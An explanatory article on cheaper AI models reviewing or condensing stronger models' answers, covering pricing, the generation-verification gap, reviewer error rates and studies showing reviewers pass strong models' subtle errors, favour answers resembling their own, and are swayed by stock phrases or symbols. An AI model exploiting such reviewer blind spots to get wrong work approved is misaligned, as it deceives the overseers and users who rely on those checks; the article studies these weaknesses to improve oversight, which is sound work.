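# Weaker AI models reviewing or summarising the work of stronger ones, and what this means for users who cannot check the result

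## What it means for a weaker model to check or shorten a stronger model's work

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write answers to questions. Companies that build products on them often use two in sequence. One model writes the answer, and a second checks, rewrites or shortens it before a person reads it. The second model is usually smaller and cheaper, so a weaker model tends to check a stronger one's work.

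Suppose a homeowner wants a car charger thirty metres from the fuse box and asks an assistant app what cable to buy. A strong model calculates the current and the voltage lost along the cable, then recommends a size. It adds that this size is only suitable if no part of the cable runs through thermal insulation, which traps heat and would make a thicker cable necessary. A weaker model then either reviews the draft and approves it, or shortens it from six paragraphs to two sentences. The homeowner reads the result and buys cable based on it.

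The model that writes the answer is the *author model*, which research papers often call the generator. A model that judges the answer is a *reviewer*, which the papers call a verifier or a judge. The homeowner is a *non-expert*, someone who could not have produced or corrected the answer from their own knowledge.

### Reviewing, editing and condensing

The cheap model may be doing any of three jobs, and they go wrong differently.

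A reviewer leaves the text unchanged and either accepts the answer, rejects it, or writes a criticism for somebody else to act on, such as a person or the author model on a second attempt. An accept-or-reject verdict can pass a bad answer or block a good one. If the cable size is wrong and the reviewer passes it, the homeowner is no worse off than with no reviewer, except for any extra confidence they may get from the word "checked".

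Because an editing model changes the text, it can add errors as well as remove them. It might correct a wrong cable size, but it might also replace a right one with a wrong one. The net effect of editing therefore has to be calculated differently from that of reviewing.

Of these jobs, condensing is the one that can mislead even when every sentence is true of something in the original, because it leaves things out. If the model drops the condition about insulation, a recommendation that was right for some houses becomes a recommendation for all of them. Researchers use the word *faithfulness* for whether a summary or an edit says only what its source supports. The shortened cable advice fails that test, although the weaker model invented nothing. In practice the jobs overlap, since a model told to shorten a text will usually reword it too.

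### Why the work goes to a cheaper model

Developers have weaker models check or shorten stronger models' work mostly to save money. They pay for language models by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word, and tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, cost $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of ordinary length, a fortieth of the Opus price and an eightieth of the price of Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 and $40). The spread was narrower at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra and $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol.

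Suppose a question is 500 tokens long and the answer is 2,000. Opus 5.5 writes the answer for about 4.2 cents. A reviewer then reads all 2,500 tokens and writes perhaps 500 of its own. The review adds 2 cents if Opus 5.5 does it, nearly half the cost of the answer, but only a twentieth of a cent if Haiku 5.5 does it. At a million answers a day, reviews cost $20,000 a day with Opus and $500 with Haiku, so a product manager will lean towards Haiku.

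Speed and volume are also reasons to use a weaker model, because a person waiting for a reply also waits for the review. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*, a news report on the release of Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026, lists live support, voice agents, summarization and extraction among the model's uses. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, describes the model as a companion to larger Claude models that makes it practical to add summarization and "compaction" to complex products. Compaction means shortening the record of a long conversation or job so that a model can continue from the short version. The page is good evidence of what Anthropic sells the model for, but much weaker evidence of how many customers use it that way or how well it does the job.

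### Smaller, cheaper and weaker

A *smaller* model has fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. A *cheaper* model costs less to run. A *weaker* model is less accurate on the task in question, so the same model can be weak at one task and adequate at another. People tend to confuse these three terms. Smaller and cheaper models are usually weaker than large models of the same generation, but exceptions are not unusual.

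Time produces many of them. In October 2025 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* described a small model with coding performance similar to that of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model that had been state of the art five months earlier, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. A year later it happened again within the small models themselves. Haiku 5.5 sells for a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price per token on most requests, yet The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* gives its score on a test of operating a computer as 72.4%, against 15.7% for the older model. (These are the company's own figures. Sonnet 5.5, the next model up, scored 83.9%, so within its own generation Haiku 5.5 was still the weaker one.)

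According to the same report, running Haiku 5.5 saves about 75% on average, not 90%, because long prompts got a smaller discount and the new model splits text into slightly more tokens. Developers care about the price of the whole job, which depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price of each.

A larger model can also be weaker than a smaller one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared open models whose parameter counts are public. On one band of hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters, got roughly 40% of its attempts right, while the newer Qwen3-32B, with less than half as many parameters, got about 60%. If Qwen2.5-72B reviewed Qwen3-32B's work on these problems, a weaker model would be checking a stronger one.

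### When checking is easier than solving

People who expect a weaker model to be useful as a reviewer usually argue that checking takes less ability than solving. For example, finding two whole numbers other than 1 and 8,051 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 times 97 does takes a minute. The gap becomes enormous with much larger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that internet security depends on a problem like this through RSA encryption, because a computer can check a proposed solution in a split second but finding one is practically impossible. He draws the hopeful conclusion that an unreliable solution from an AI is acceptable if checking it is far easier than producing it.

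Machine-learning researchers call this the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to psychologists' distinction between recalling a name and recognising it when somebody says it, and to the P versus NP question in computer science. That question asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

One hopeful theoretical result is that a model can learn to check answers it would rarely produce itself, at least if it has been trained on that particular kind of check. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers reviewers whose scores come from a language model's own probabilities. It proves that such a model can become an accurate checker while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor, so a tiny chance can stay tiny. The paper tested this on the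 Hamiltonian cycle problem (find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once), using checkers trained from a model of about one billion parameters.

How far this carries over depends heavily on the task. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard tasks are to check with how hard they are to do. A filled sudoku grid takes moments to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and this last case is close to what people ask chatbots for. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for code, but nobody has an answer key for the homeowner's cable.

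*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains why some tasks are harder to check than others. If a question has exactly one right answer, any model that can solve it can also check it by solving it and comparing, so checking is never harder than solving. Checking can be harder when a question has many right answers, because the author model can pick an easy one while the reviewer has to judge whatever answer it receives, including borderline cases. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is about as hard as factoring it. The check becomes easy if the author also supplies the two primes, so the difficulty of checking can depend on what accompanies the answer.

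The evidence from language models is mixed. *The Future of Facts* cites work by West and colleagues in which models generated better than they checked, and another study that found no gap between the two when Qwen-2 was tested on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It disputes the second study's conclusion and argues that a gap does exist for facts. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that checking is always easier.

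The solve-and-compare method causes problems when the reviewer is weaker than the author model. If the only way to check the cable size is to work it out again, a reviewer that gets cable sizes wrong more often than the author model will reject good answers, and it will pass bad ones whenever it makes the same mistake. The reviewer can confirm that a particular step is wrong by looking at that step, but to confirm that the whole answer is right, it has to consider everything, including conditions that the author model left out. A cautious reviewer can reject whatever it cannot follow, but it will then reject some right answers, and an assessment of the reviewer needs to count those too.

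### The errors left after review

Two rates measure how well a reviewer tells right answers from wrong ones. The *true positive rate* is the share of right answers it accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Both are needed, because a reviewer that approves everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Suppose an author model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, so that 10% of its answers are wrong before review. A reviewer that accepts 95% of the right answers approves 855 of them. If it rejects 68% of the 100 wrong answers, it approves the other 32, and 3.6% of all approved answers are wrong. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong answers, it approves 83 of them, and 8.8% of all approved answers are wrong.

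| | No review | Reviewer rejects 17% of wrong answers | Reviewer rejects 68% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that reach the reader | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong answers that reach the reader | 100 | 83 | 32 |
| Share of those answers that are wrong | 10% | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 17 | 68 |

Zhou and colleagues measured both the 68% and the 17% using a single reviewer on mathematics answers, the first for a weak author model and the second for a strong one. Everything else in the example is assumed, including the author model's 90%, which stays fixed only to isolate the effect of the reviewer. A weak author model would normally be wrong more often.

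The general rule is short. Write *a* for the share of the author model's answers that are right, TPR for the true positive rate and TNR for the true negative rate. Then

share of approved answers that are wrong = (1 − *a*)(1 − TNR) / [*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*)(1 − TNR)].

Review multiplies the odds that an approved answer is wrong by (1 − TNR)/TPR. This factor is about 0.34 for the better reviewer in the example and 0.87 for the worse one. Review helps only when the factor is below 1, which requires TPR and TNR to add up to more than 100%. A reviewer that accepted 70% of right answers and rejected 17% of wrong ones would leave 11.6% of approved answers wrong, a higher share than without review.

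In the 17% case, 45 of the 62 answers the reviewer rejects are right. That share rises as the author model improves. Suppose the author model is right 990 times in 1,000, and the reviewer still accepts 95% of right answers and catches 17% of wrong ones. The reviewer now rejects about 50 right answers to catch fewer than 2 wrong ones, and the error rate among accepted answers falls only from 1% to about 0.9%.

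A system can ask the author model to try again after each rejection. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) treats the expected accuracy of such a system, with unlimited retries, as equal to *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example, precision is 96.4% with the better reviewer and 91.2% with the worse. But this treats all questions as alike. If the author model gets a question wrong every time, any answer the reviewer eventually accepts will be wrong.

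The homeowner sees none of these rates. About one approved answer in 28 is wrong with the better reviewer and about one in 11 with the worse, but the two look identical on the screen. Evaluating any such arrangement therefore means finding out how the weaker model changes the error rate and whether the person who reads the result can notice the errors that remain. A more accurate author model may not make those errors easier to notice. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), the most accurate models tended to rank lowest on how well their explanations let a rater tell right answers from wrong ones, though the raters were themselves language models.

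## Fifteen models checking one another's answers

The 68% and 17% in the worked example come from an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues had fifteen language models answer the same questions, then mark one another's answers and their own. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The other was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. This gave 225 pairings of author and reviewer, including weak models checking strong ones and strong models checking weak ones.

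By late 2026 all fifteen models were well behind those that companies sell, so their exact scores are mostly of historical interest. The more useful findings are how a reviewer's two rates change when the problem gets harder, or when the author model or the reviewer improves, because these patterns are more likely to hold for newer models.

### How the experiment worked

Just over half of the questions (2,347) were mathematics problems from eight test sets, ranging from school word problems to competition problems. Another 1,196 were college-level multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test. The remaining 901 tested reasoning in ordinary language, through logic exercises, short passages to analyse and graduate-level science questions. Every question had a known answer, which the researchers used for marking but did not show to the reviewers.

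Each model answered each question 64 times, for more than four million answers in total. The researchers defined a model's ability on a question as the share of its answers that were correct, and measured how easy the question was by averaging that share over all fifteen models. For the reviewing stage, they picked eight of each model's 64 answers to a question, four right and four wrong where there were enough of each. The reviewing model read the question and one answer, wrote out its reasoning, and then judged the answer correct or incorrect.

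A simple comparison of author models would mix up the author's ability with the difficulty of the question, because a weak model makes mistakes on easy questions while a strong model makes most of its mistakes on hard ones. To measure true negative rates, Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions that each of the fifteen models had got wrong at least once, and randomly drew one wrong answer per question from each author. They repeated the draw eight times and took the mean. They measured true positive rates the same way, using right answers instead of wrong ones.

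### Hard problems and rejected right answers

Harder problems mainly led reviewers to reject more correct answers. In all three subject areas, the true positive rate (the share of correct answers accepted) rose steadily from the hardest quarter of the problems to the easiest. The true negative rate (the share of wrong answers rejected) showed no consistent trend, so difficulty alone did not lead reviewers to accept more wrong answers.

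The reason seems to be that reviewers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same colour, and the bags match if he picks either of those two, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models in the study, got this right, but GPT-4o, as its reviewer, calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

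To find out how common this was, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o's reviews and the correct answers. On hard problems, it found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections. The rest either had some other cause or contained a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

Solving and comparing can do worse than tossing a coin, as it did on the hardest language-reasoning problems. Suppose a question has three options and the reviewer always picks a wrong one. It will reject every right answer, because none matches its own. It will reject a wrong answer only if the author picked the other wrong option, which happens about half the time. The true positive rate is 0 and the true negative rate is 50%, so their average is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This does not happen when questions have ten options or open-ended answers, because two wrong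 models will seldom give the same answer by chance.

### Why a strong author's errors get through

The author model's ability affected how often reviewers caught wrong answers far more than how often they accepted right ones. Most reviewers accepted more than 70% of right answers whichever model had written them, and somewhat more when the author model was strong. But the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that reviewers rejected, dropped sharply as author models improved, in all three subject areas and for nearly all reviewers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

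Another example from the paper shows how this can happen with the same reviewer and the same problem. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The problem is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2 (probability 1/36) or both choose odd primes (probability 25/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added the case where the sum is odd and concluded that the probability was 100%. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o stated near the start that both numbers have to be odd for the sum to be even, which overlooks 2 + 2. It reasoned correctly from there and arrived at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false statement in its review, confirmed each later step and accepted the answer.

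Qwen2.5-72B was able to solve the problem, as it showed by redoing the calculation when it reviewed Llama's answer. When it reviewed GPT-4o's answer, it only followed the steps given. The error was also an omission, like the missing condition about insulation in the homeowner's advice, and omissions are hard to notice when checking an answer line by line because no line contains the mistake.

Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation on 98,782 wrong answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini to look for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and failure to reach a conclusion. It found these in a smaller share of the wrong answers from better models. This supports the explanation, but less strongly than the size of the sample suggests. GPT-4.1-mini is itself a small model and was not given the right answers, so it may have missed the stronger models'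 errors for the same reason that the reviewers did.

Mistakes in the answer keys may also account for some of the fall. If a key is wrong, a model's right answer counts as an error, and a reviewer that accepts it counts as having missed one. This would affect the results for strong models more than weak ones, because strong models make fewer real errors and the false ones would be a larger share of their total. But wrong keys seem unlikely to explain a fall as steep as the one from 68% to 17%, and the example about primes involves no such mistake.

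The researchers tested whether two prompts would help Qwen2.5-72B review answers to the mathematics problems. One told it to solve the problem before reading the answer critically, and the other asked it to check the answer step by step. Under both prompts, the true negative rate still fell as the models that wrote the answers got stronger.

### What a better reviewer adds

Overall, models that were better at solving problems were also better at reviewing answers, and the relation was close to a straight line. The researchers scored reviewing by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. When they sorted the problems by difficulty, this relation held only for problems of medium difficulty.

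On mathematics problems that the fifteen models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, better solvers were also better at checking answers, as expected. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and checked answers with a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with roughly 70% for a model that solved half of them. On harder problems, which the models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B was still much better at solving than Qwen2.5-72B, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Apparently neither was good enough at these problems for the difference in solving ability to affect how well they checked answers.

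On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies as reviewers differed by about 10 percentage points. Solving ability cannot explain that gap. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it comes from differences in the ability to spot subtle mistakes in another model's reasoning. A developer choosing between two strong reviewers would therefore have to test them on reviewing, since their problem-solving scores will not show which one reviews better.

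The paper then examines when a cheap reviewer can replace an expensive one. It compares GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B by how much each raises the share of right answers when the system keeps only the answers the reviewer accepts. The gap narrowed on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when the author model was strong. A product manager could use the cheaper reviewer in these cases and lose little, but only because both reviewers did poorly. With strong authors, neither raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 percentage points at any level of difficulty. On language reasoning with the strongest author, both caught fewer than half of the errors. Qwen2.5-7B caught more of them than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o kept a slight overall lead because it rejected fewer right answers.

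A company that already pays for a strong author therefore gains little by paying for a better reviewer. Strong reviewers helped weaker authors more. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points without review, but by only 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered the answers of both. On the same problems, the small Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o as its reviewer got 95.4% right, against 95.2% for GPT-4o answering alone, and used 193 GPT-4o tokens per problem instead of 482. Qwen3-4B got 93.8% right without a reviewer, however, so there was little room for improvement. The figures with review count only accepted answers, which assumes that the author can try again after a rejection.

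### Reasoning models as reviewers

The main experiment used models that write fairly short explanations. Reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer, seem the most likely exceptions to the pattern. An appendix reports tests of two of them as reviewers, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, both in "thinking" mode.

However, their true negative rates rose as problems got easier, which had not happened with the ordinary models, so longer reasoning seems to help a reviewer find errors in problems it can handle. Like the ordinary models, they rejected more right answers on harder problems and caught fewer errors as the author models got stronger, although the fall in errors caught was apparently less steep. Another appendix shows the same two trends in mathematics for Qwen3-235B, a reviewer with more than three times as many parameters as any open model in the main experiment.

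The answers in these tests still came from the original fifteen models, so the appendices do not cover a cheap model reviewing an answer by a strong reasoning model, which is now an important case. The results so far suggest that the true negative rate would be low there, but that is an extrapolation.

### Reviewers that cannot answer the question

The study of fifteen models relates a reviewer's ability to its accuracy over whole groups of problems. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison question by question. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full model answers, spending about an hour on each. A typical question gives the payments on a two-year telephone lease and asks how the lease affects the company's accounts after nine months. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test, MT-Bench, whose answers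 they had corrected by hand.

Six models, from the tiny Gemma 2 2B up to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Human experts marked the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part was wrong. Five of the six then reviewed the answers. (Gemma could not keep to the required format.) Since each reviewer had also answered the questions itself, the researchers could separate those it had got right from those it had got wrong.

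They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table gives kappa for reviewers that judged one answer at a time, either with no help or with the expert's answer for reference.

| Reviewer | Had answered correctly, no help | Had answered correctly, expert's answer | Had answered wrongly, no help | Had answered wrongly, expert's answer |
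|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without help, no reviewer reached a kappa above 0.18 on questions it had answered wrongly. With the expert's answer, all of them reached at least 0.56 on the same questions. Qwen 2.5 7B with the expert's answer agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without it, so at least on these questions, having a correct answer to compare with mattered more than model size. The individual figures have margins of up to 0.14 either way, and kappa depends partly on the mix of right and wrong answers, which differs between the columns. But the drop from questions a reviewer had answered correctly to those it had answered wrongly is much larger than the margins for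 every reviewer except Yi, which did badly on both.

Giving a reviewer a wrong reference answer can be worse than giving it none. In one test, the experts altered their own answers so that they looked the same but reached a wrong result. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five reviewers' average agreement with the experts was 0.46 with no reference answer, 0.69 with the true one and 0.21 with the altered one. With an answer to an unrelated question, it was 0.50, so the reviewers ignored obviously irrelevant answers, but plausible wrong ones led them to reject right answers. A weak reviewer that solves the problem first gives itself such a reference whenever it gets the problem wrong. When GPT-4o had to pick the better of two answers to questions it had failed, its agreement with the experts fell from 0.30 with no reference to 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. Using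 a reviewer's own answer this way had no consistent effect when reviewers judged one answer at a time.

Without a trustworthy reference, then, a reviewer seems to need the ability to answer the question on its own. Even that does not seem to be enough, because Qwen2.5-72B could answer the question about primes and still accepted a wrong solution to it. A weaker reviewer can by definition answer fewer questions than the author model, and the ones it cannot answer probably include most of those the author model gets wrong.

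### Mistakes that models share

How often a reviewer that solves and compares passes a wrong answer depends on how similar its mistakes are to the author's, and similarity is harder to measure than it sounds. Take two models that are each right 90% of the time and whose errors have nothing to do with each other. They will still both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure called error consistency corrects for this with the formula

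similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept the formula but changed what counts as agreement. Under the older measure, two models that choose different wrong options count as agreeing, because both are wrong. The new measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts that as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, not only its top choice. For a question with *n* options,

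observed agreement = the sum over the options of *p*₁ × *p*₂, averaged over all questions

expected agreement = *q*₁ × *q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) / (*n* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the two models give to an option and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right one. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

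The researchers then had nine models review 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The reviewers did not see the correct answers. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure the models' accuracy and similarity. Reviewers gave higher scores to models that were similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

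Part of that correlation arises because good models resemble other good models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were significant for all nine reviewers. The effect tended to be stronger for smaller reviewers. Goel and colleagues claim only a correlation. To show that similarity causes the higher scores, they would have to make a model less similar to its reviewer without making it worse, and nobody has a good method for doing that.

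It also matters whether a reviewer is lenient towards everyone or only towards mistakes it shares. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, sets out a test that uses only wrong answers and hides which model wrote them. The test measures whether a reviewer accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models', after adjusting for the reviewer's general leniency and how easily each model's errors pass review. Krumdick and colleagues had made a rougher comparison. On average, their reviewers wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models', and the difference was largest when the reviewers had no reference answer or only one they had written themselves.

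Using a different model as the reviewer only partly solves this, because different models can also be similar, but choosing one from a different family helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that review across families often improved results more than self-review or review within a family. It also found that as models get stronger, they become worse at reviewing their own work and better at reviewing other families' work. If that holds for current models, the most convenient arrangement, a company's small model checking its large one, is not the best available.

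Diversity among models may also be declining. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of the research, reports a similar result for newer models. It estimates that the verdicts of nine leading models contain about as much information as two independent votes, which limits what a developer can gain by adding reviewers.

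### Newer evidence, and questions without an answer key

Work from 2026 has mostly treated the finding about strong authors as a warning about how to test reviewers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a reviewer can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors that the author model tends to make. Developers should therefore test the reviewer on the author model's own wrong answers, not on artificial ones or another model's.

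Published figures for reviewers often do not meet that standard. *Checking the Checkers* reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a small model that scores mathematics answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial, so the 2.0% is weak evidence of how many of a strong author's errors it would accept. The review also reports that an ordinary language model had the opposite tendency on a standard set of mathematics problems, accepting 33.6% of wrong answers and rejecting 16.2% of right ones.

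Reviewers accept some wrong answers because of features unrelated to the reasoning. According to the same review, single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average share of wrong answers accepted to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. The figures were 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Larger reviewers did not reliably accept fewer wrong answers.

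*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) comes closest to a test on errors by more recent models. It examined wrong outputs from two leading AI companies' models that a lightweight set of automatic checks had let through. The two models and the best reader in the study could at most weakly recognise these outputs as wrong. This is what one would expect if strong models' errors are still hard to see, but the paper covers only two models, both below the top tier of their time, and presents the result as motivation for further work, "not a law".

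The largest gap in this evidence is that nearly all of it concerns questions with known answers. Researchers need an answer key to calculate a true negative rate, so they study mathematics, multiple-choice tests and finance problems with a definite result. Even so, in *No Free Labels*, three people marked each answer with the correct solution in front of them and were unanimous on only 54% of the answers. The researchers left out the 14% that had no clear verdict. Much of what people ask chatbots is closer to that 14%, and reviewers may well do worse on it than on questions with clear answers.

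A company that wants to know how well its reviewer works on its customers' questions will therefore have to pay experts to mark a sample. It cannot save much of that cost by having the weaker model mark most of the answers and correcting statistically for its bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a 2025 conference paper, proves that when the reviewer is no more accurate than the model it judges, no such correction can cut the number of expert-marked answers needed by more than half.

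## Combining cheap checks, escalating doubtful cases, and proof checkers

Developers who have only weak reviewers can still do better than relying on one of them. They can let many reviewers vote and give the better ones more weight, or let a cheap reviewer settle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to an expert or an expensive model. In mathematics and some programming, they can use a proof checker, a simple program that confirms each step of a proof and does not need to be good at finding proofs.

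### Weighting the votes of many weak reviewers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that picks one answer from many by combining the scores of weak reviewers. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Then 33 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored every answer. Some were ordinary language models that answered yes or no, and others were *reward models*, which developers train to rate an answer's quality with a number.

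Simply averaging the scores hardly helped. Choosing answers by the average score from ten highly ranked reward models gave a right answer to 69.1% of the questions, compared with 68.4% when taking Llama's first answer. A plain average counts every reviewer equally, although the best and worst differed by up to 37.5 percentage points in how often they picked a right answer.

Reviewers also use different scales, so Weaver first makes each one's scores run from 0 to 1:

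new score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

It then turns the scores into votes to accept or reject. To set the cut-off, it needs the right answers to only 5 to 10 questions, at most 1% of the test. Next it drops reviewers that almost always vote the same way, whether to accept or reject. For instance, if between 20% and 80% of the answers are right, it drops any reviewer that accepts fewer than 20% or more than 80% of all the answers.

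Weaver has almost no right answers to compare the remaining reviewers' votes against, so it estimates each reviewer's accuracy from how often the reviewers agree. Suppose three reviewers, A, B and C, make independent mistakes and are each as good at accepting right answers as at rejecting wrong ones. If A votes correctly 90% of the time and B 80%, they agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of answers. If C votes correctly 70% of the time, it agrees with A on 66% and with B on 62%.

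Weaver works backwards from the three rates of agreement to the accuracies that would produce them, here 90%, 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the method also has to assume that most reviewers do better than a coin toss. (The real system estimates a true positive rate and a true negative rate for each reviewer, and uses the few labelled questions to estimate what share of the answers is right.)

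The accuracies then become weights through Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all answers are right, and A accepts an answer that B and C reject. The odds that it is right are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.96,

which is a 49% chance. A simple vote would have gone two to one against the answer.

All this depends on the reviewers' mistakes being unrelated. If B and C come from the same family and share mistakes, they might agree on 78% of answers instead of 62%. The same calculation would then estimate accuracy at 96% for B, 81% for C and 76% for A, even though A is actually the best of the three. Goel and colleagues found that models do often share mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra reviewer added less than the one before, which they attribute partly to similar biases on hard questions.

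### What Weaver's accuracy does and does not measure

The table gives average accuracy over the four tests. The comparison model, o3-mini, is a reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, first answer | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, answer that Weaver picks from 100 | 87.7% |
| o3-mini, first answer | 86.7% |
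| Perfect choice from Llama's 100 answers | 91.9% |

The gain over Llama's first answer is large, but the one-point lead over o3-mini is too small to mean much. When the researchers compared rules for dropping reviewers, the best single rule averaged 85.2%, compared with 79.4% when they dropped none. They also report two averages, 84.5% and 87.5%, for set-ups that look similar, with labels for 1% of the questions.

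More importantly for a company with a strong author model, Weaver's reviewers never checked o3-mini's answers. They chose among answers from a 70-billion-parameter author, which was about as large as the largest reviewer and got nearly a third of its first attempts wrong. The paper does use the phrase "weak-to-strong verification", but to describe a small system catching up with a larger one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama with reviewers no bigger than itself reached 70.0%, close to the 71.6% that the 70-billion-parameter Llama got by majority vote. Since reviewers catch fewer errors as author models improve, the gain could be much smaller with a strong author.

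Choosing among answers is also easier than judging whether an answer is correct. Weaver only has to rank one right answer above the wrong ones, and it always returns an answer. On about 8% of the questions, all 100 answers were wrong, so the user would have received a wrong one.

The full system also takes a lot of computation, since 33 reviewers scoring 100 answers makes 3,300 reviews per question. The researchers therefore trained a model with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and, by their figures, cut the computation for reviewing by up to 99.97%. But they trained it on 80% of the questions in a test and evaluated it on the other 20%, so a developer would probably have to train a new one for each kind of question. The author model also has to write 100 answers per question, as before.

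### Sending doubtful answers to a better check

Most products cannot afford to generate 100 answers per question, but they may be able to afford an expensive check on some answers. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule with two thresholds. A cheap reviewer scores each answer from 0 to 1. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to an expensive check, whose result is final.

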